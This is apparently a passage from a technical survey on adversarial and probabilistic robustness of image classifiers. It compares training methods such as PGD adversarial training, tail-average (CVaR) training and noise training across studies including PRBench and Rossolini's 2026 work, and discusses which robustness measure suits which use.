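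The 17.9-point gap between the robust ImageNet models and the best ordinary model has several causes. The best ordinary model, CoCa, has 91.0% accuracy and learned from a huge collection of captioned web images. Most of the robust models used only the standard training set, so part of the gap comes from having less data. Bunzel's table also gives 91.0% as the best result without extra data, so the filter for extra data evidently failed.

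Comparing robust and ordinary networks with exactly the same architecture still does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. For many ImageNet architectures, Bunzel used the accuracy of an ordinary network trained with an original recipe, although a newer and better recipe was available. One robust ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, which may be due to the older recipe. On CIFAR-10, many robust models were also trained on extra photographs or generated images, while their ordinary counterparts were not. Ordinary networks trained on the same images might be more accurate, which would widen the accuracy gap between ordinary and robust networks.

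Some figure captions contradict the tables. In one caption, every robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 64% or less, but the average in the tables is 87.5%. The tables are more trustworthy because their averages and gaps are consistent. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench was from 2024, so the survey, compiled in July 2026, contains no robust models from the previous year and a half.

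### Accuracy and robustness among ordinary models

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared the robustness of 18 ImageNet models, all designed for accuracy. They drew 1,000 test images, excluded those that a model already misclassified, and searched for the smallest change that made the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class. A larger minimum change means a more robust model.

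For six of the models, they fitted the average $\ell_\infty$ change on a 0 to 1 pixel scale as

$$0.029\,\ln(\text{error rate})+0.062$$

The formula gives a change of about 0.038 for AlexNet (2012), which has a 43.1% error rate, and about 0.011 for NASNet (2017), which has a 17.3% error rate. Each halving of the error rate lowers the change by 0.02.

The downward slope is weaker evidence than it seems, because Su and colleagues fitted the line only to models on the Pareto frontier, where no other model is both more accurate and more robust. There, higher accuracy always comes with lower robustness, whatever the rest of the data look like. Some of the other models do not fit the pattern. A small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was among the easiest to fool, and within several families the deeper networks were both more accurate and slightly more robust to $\ell_\infty$ changes. The formula also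 gives zero robustness at about 88% accuracy, which the best ImageNet models have since passed.

This survey suggests that designing architectures for accuracy did not also make them robust. It included no adversarially trained models, so it can't show how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. Architecture affected robustness more than the number of parameters did, which is another reason to compare models with the same architecture when estimating that reduction.

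### Robustness to most changes

All these figures for robustness depend on the single worst change to each image. Probabilistic robustness is a softer requirement. The designer chooses a probability distribution $P$ over the perturbation set, often uniform, and a tolerance $\rho$. A model is probabilistically robust at an input $x$ with label $y$ if

$$\Pr_{\delta\sim P}\big[\text{the model predicts } y \text{ for } x+\delta\big]\;\ge\;1-\rho$$

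With $\rho=0.01$, the model may fail on up to 1% of the allowed changes. Robey and colleagues extended this to any loss function by replacing the maximum loss with a quantile, the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction $\rho$ of the changes.

They also proved that this requirement can add almost no error. If two equally common classes are each normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and means a distance of 2 from the midpoint between them, the best classifier has a clean error of 2.3%. Against an adversary with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, the lowest possible error is 15.9%. But in 10,000 dimensions, 99% of random changes within the same budget move an input less than about 0.023 towards the boundary, so the error under the probabilistic criterion with a 1% tolerance is only 2.4%. The extra error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ for any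 fixed tolerance above zero.

The conflict with accuracy disappears here because the requirement is much weaker. In this example, tolerating 1% of random changes has the same effect as cutting the adversary's budget by 98%.

#### Training on the tail average

A quantile is hard to minimise directly, so Robey and colleagues trained on the average of the worst share $\rho$ of the losses. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) in finance, and it is never smaller than the quantile. For the earlier input with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.3, the average of the worst half is 1.2. The tail average has a convenient formula:

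$$\min_{\alpha}\;\;\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb E_{\delta\sim P}\Big[\max\big(L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\alpha,\;0\big)\Big]$$

Training alternates between finding $\alpha$ and improving the model:

1. The program draws several random changes to each image and computes the loss on each.
2. It adjusts the threshold $\alpha$ until roughly a share $\rho$ of the losses lie above it, and repeats this with fresh draws.
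3. It updates the model using only the draws above the threshold.

The search for $\alpha$ is convex for any model, unlike the search for the worst change to an image. The table gives Robey and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The last column gives the share of test images on which the model withstood at least 99% of random changes.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Robust to 99% of changes |
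|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Random noise | 94.21% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Tail average | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

Tail-average training kept nearly all the clean accuracy and gave the best probabilistic robustness, but it provided almost no resistance to attack. On SVHN it was more accurate than ordinary training on clean images, at 95.0% compared with 94.4%, but its accuracy under attack was only 3.1%.

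The low accuracy under attack is expected because random draws miss the worst case in high dimensions. For a linear model with equal weights on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the worst of 20 draws moves the score only about 2% as far as the worst $\ell_\infty$ change, so training on a tail average over so few draws does little to make the model resist an attack. Robey and colleagues nevertheless found that lowering $\rho$ improved accuracy under attack, though it somewhat reduced clean accuracy.

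### PRBench: which images count?

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models and seven datasets. They found that adversarial training usually gave better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it, and cautiously suggested that there may be little practical need for the specialised methods.

The two groups disagree mainly because they use different denominators. Robey and colleagues counted every test image, so an image that the model misclassifies without noise normally counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues treated this as an inconsistency and counted only the images that the model classifies correctly without noise. Making this change to Robey and colleagues' figures reverses the ranking. About 97.6% of the images that the adversarially trained model classifies correctly are also robust to 99% of changes ($82.32/84.38$),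 compared with 94.4% for tail-average training.

The next table gives PRBench results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column is the column before it multiplied by clean accuracy, and it estimates the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and robustly. KL-PGD searches for the input change that most alters the model's output and trains on it. AT-PR looks for an adversarial example surrounded by a large region of other adversarial examples.

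| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Robust to 99% of changes, correct images | Robust to 99% of changes, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| Tail average | 89.91% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 98.22% | 81.9% |
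| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 98.14% | 85.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 84.8% |

Counting only the images a model classifies correctly measures how stable its correct predictions are. The last column is the relevant one for someone who wants as many right answers as possible on noisy images. There, training with plain random noise ranks first, and standard adversarial training does worse than ordinary training.

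The two studies also disagree about how the tail average compares with plain noise. In PRBench it did worse on both measures, while Robey and colleagues found it far better. Its clean accuracy was also four points lower in PRBench. The result evidently depends on settings such as $\rho$, and it remains unclear from these studies whether the tail average improves on plain noise. Robey and colleagues described their method as needing much less computation than adversarial training, but in PRBench it took 61 seconds per pass over the data, compared with 30 for PGD training and 3 for plain noise.

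Both studies tested each image with 100 random changes, which is too few to check a 1% tolerance closely. A model that fails on 2% of changes to an image has about a 40% chance of failing at most once in 100 draws, which is enough to pass the test.

#### Stronger and different noise

Adversarial training did much better under strong noise. When Zhang and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.12 of its range, about four times the training budget, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 was right on 94.9% of noisy versions of the images it had classified correctly without noise. The figure was 70.5% for the noise-trained network and 47.1% for the ordinary one. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives roughly 80%, 66% and 45% of all images, so adversarial training did best at this noise level by either measure.

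This advantage may not carry over to larger models. For ViT-Large, a 307-million-parameter transformer pretrained on other images, the same calculation gives about 86% for adversarial training, 89% for noise training and 87% for ordinary training. The large network already handles random noise well, so on this measure any gain from adversarial training no longer makes up for the ten-point loss in clean accuracy.

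Probabilistic robustness also depends on the distribution the designer chose. The ResNet-18 trained on uniform noise fell from 70.5% to 49.3% when the strong noise was Gaussian instead, while the adversarially trained network fell only from 94.9% to 91.5%. Like Wald's minimax rule, adversarial training does not require the designer to choose a distribution.

#### A compromise from September 2026

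In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) add random noise to an adversarial search, then give slightly less weight to altered images with an extreme loss. In the theory behind the method, they derive a lower bound on probabilistic robustness and use it as the training goal.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, accuracy on strong noise (a standard PR scale setting of 0.2) rose from 77.0% under PGD training to 80.6%. Clean accuracy barely changed, but accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. The paper calls this decrease "nominal", although it is a relative drop of more than a quarter. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, accuracy on strong noise rose from 59.0% to 67.1%, while accuracy under attack fell from 24.0% to 17.3%.

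The weights probably don't explain much of the gain. The practical version weights each image by $\exp(-\beta L)$, with a suggested $\beta$ of 0.001, so images with losses of 0.1 and 2.3 get weights that differ by only 0.2%. Removing the weights lowered the CIFAR-100 result by three points, which is surprisingly large for such a small change and may partly reflect variation between training runs. Most of the improvement more plausibly comes from the noisy search.

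### Do attacks predict failures under random noise?

Engineers sometimes attack a model to test quickly whether it is safe against accidental disturbances. Carlini and colleagues argued that if a powerful search finds no successful attack, this is strong evidence of safety, but that a successful attack may have found a tiny region that random noise almost never reaches.

*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) compared random changes to images with adversarial attacks of the same size, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The random search found far fewer failures than the attacks, even though it counted an image as a failure if any of 700,000 random changes fooled the model. The two methods found similar numbers of failures only when the changes were large.

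Rossolini then asked how far random noise must lean towards an attack before it causes errors. The method takes the direction $v$ that an attack found, draws Gaussian noise around a point shifted by $\kappa$ in that direction, and rescales the result to the size of the attack:

$$\xi\sim\mathcal N(\kappa v,\,I)$$

With $\kappa=0$ this is ordinary random noise, and with a very large $\kappa$ it is the attack itself. The reference setting for $\kappa$ is the fourth root of the number of input values. For a standard ImageNet input, which has 150,528 values, that is about 20, a shift of 5% of the noise's typical length of 388. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

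| Attack | Success rate of the attack | Errors under noise leaning towards it |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% |
| One gradient step | 90.9% | 14.4% |
| Rossolini's noisy attack | 99.5% | 17.8% |

The strongest attack, PGD, was the least informative about noise because it follows the gradient to a precise point, and most nearby directions are harmless. A single gradient step succeeds less often, but the failures it finds cover a wider region. Rossolini's attack averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image at each step, which steers it towards these wider regions.

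Attack success rates can also hide differences between models. Twenty-step PGD fooled both VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and ViT-B, a transformer, on essentially every image. Under noise biased towards the direction of Rossolini's attack, VGG-16 made errors 23.4% of the time and ViT-B 8.2%. This difference is useful to someone worried about disturbances rather than attackers. But because an attack chose the direction of the bias, these percentages are not failure rates under natural noise.

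### Choosing a measure for the intended use

Average accuracy on noisy inputs is the natural measure when the noise is known and errors do little harm, as when a phone sorts slightly grainy photographs. Probabilistic robustness also limits the error rate for each input separately. This matters if the same object will produce many noisy readings, since average accuracy can be good even when the system nearly always gets a few objects wrong. A tolerance of 1% still permits up to ten million errors in a billion readings. A system whose failures would be serious therefore needs a far smaller tolerance, and checking it takes many more than 100 draws.

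Neither measure is much use for predicting what an attacker can do. If the boundary near an image is flat and Gaussian noise crosses it once in a million draws, the boundary is 4.75 standard deviations away. Noise on a standard ImageNet input is typically 388 standard deviations long, so an attacker can cross the boundary with a change about 80 times smaller than the noise. If the failure rate falls a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the boundary is only 26% further away, and the attacker's change is still 65 times smaller than the noise.

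Random testing can also mislead when nobody deliberately alters an input but other people's choices determine which errors matter. The essay *adversarial attacks and optimal control* discusses the property company Zillow, which relied on automatic price estimates that looked good on average. It quotes an observer who said the company had mistaken "an adversarial environment for a random one". A home owner is more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so a company that buys at its own estimates will lose money even if its errors average zero. A worst-case test over small input changes would also miss this loss, because the sellers, as in the test set attack, exploit errors the model already makes.
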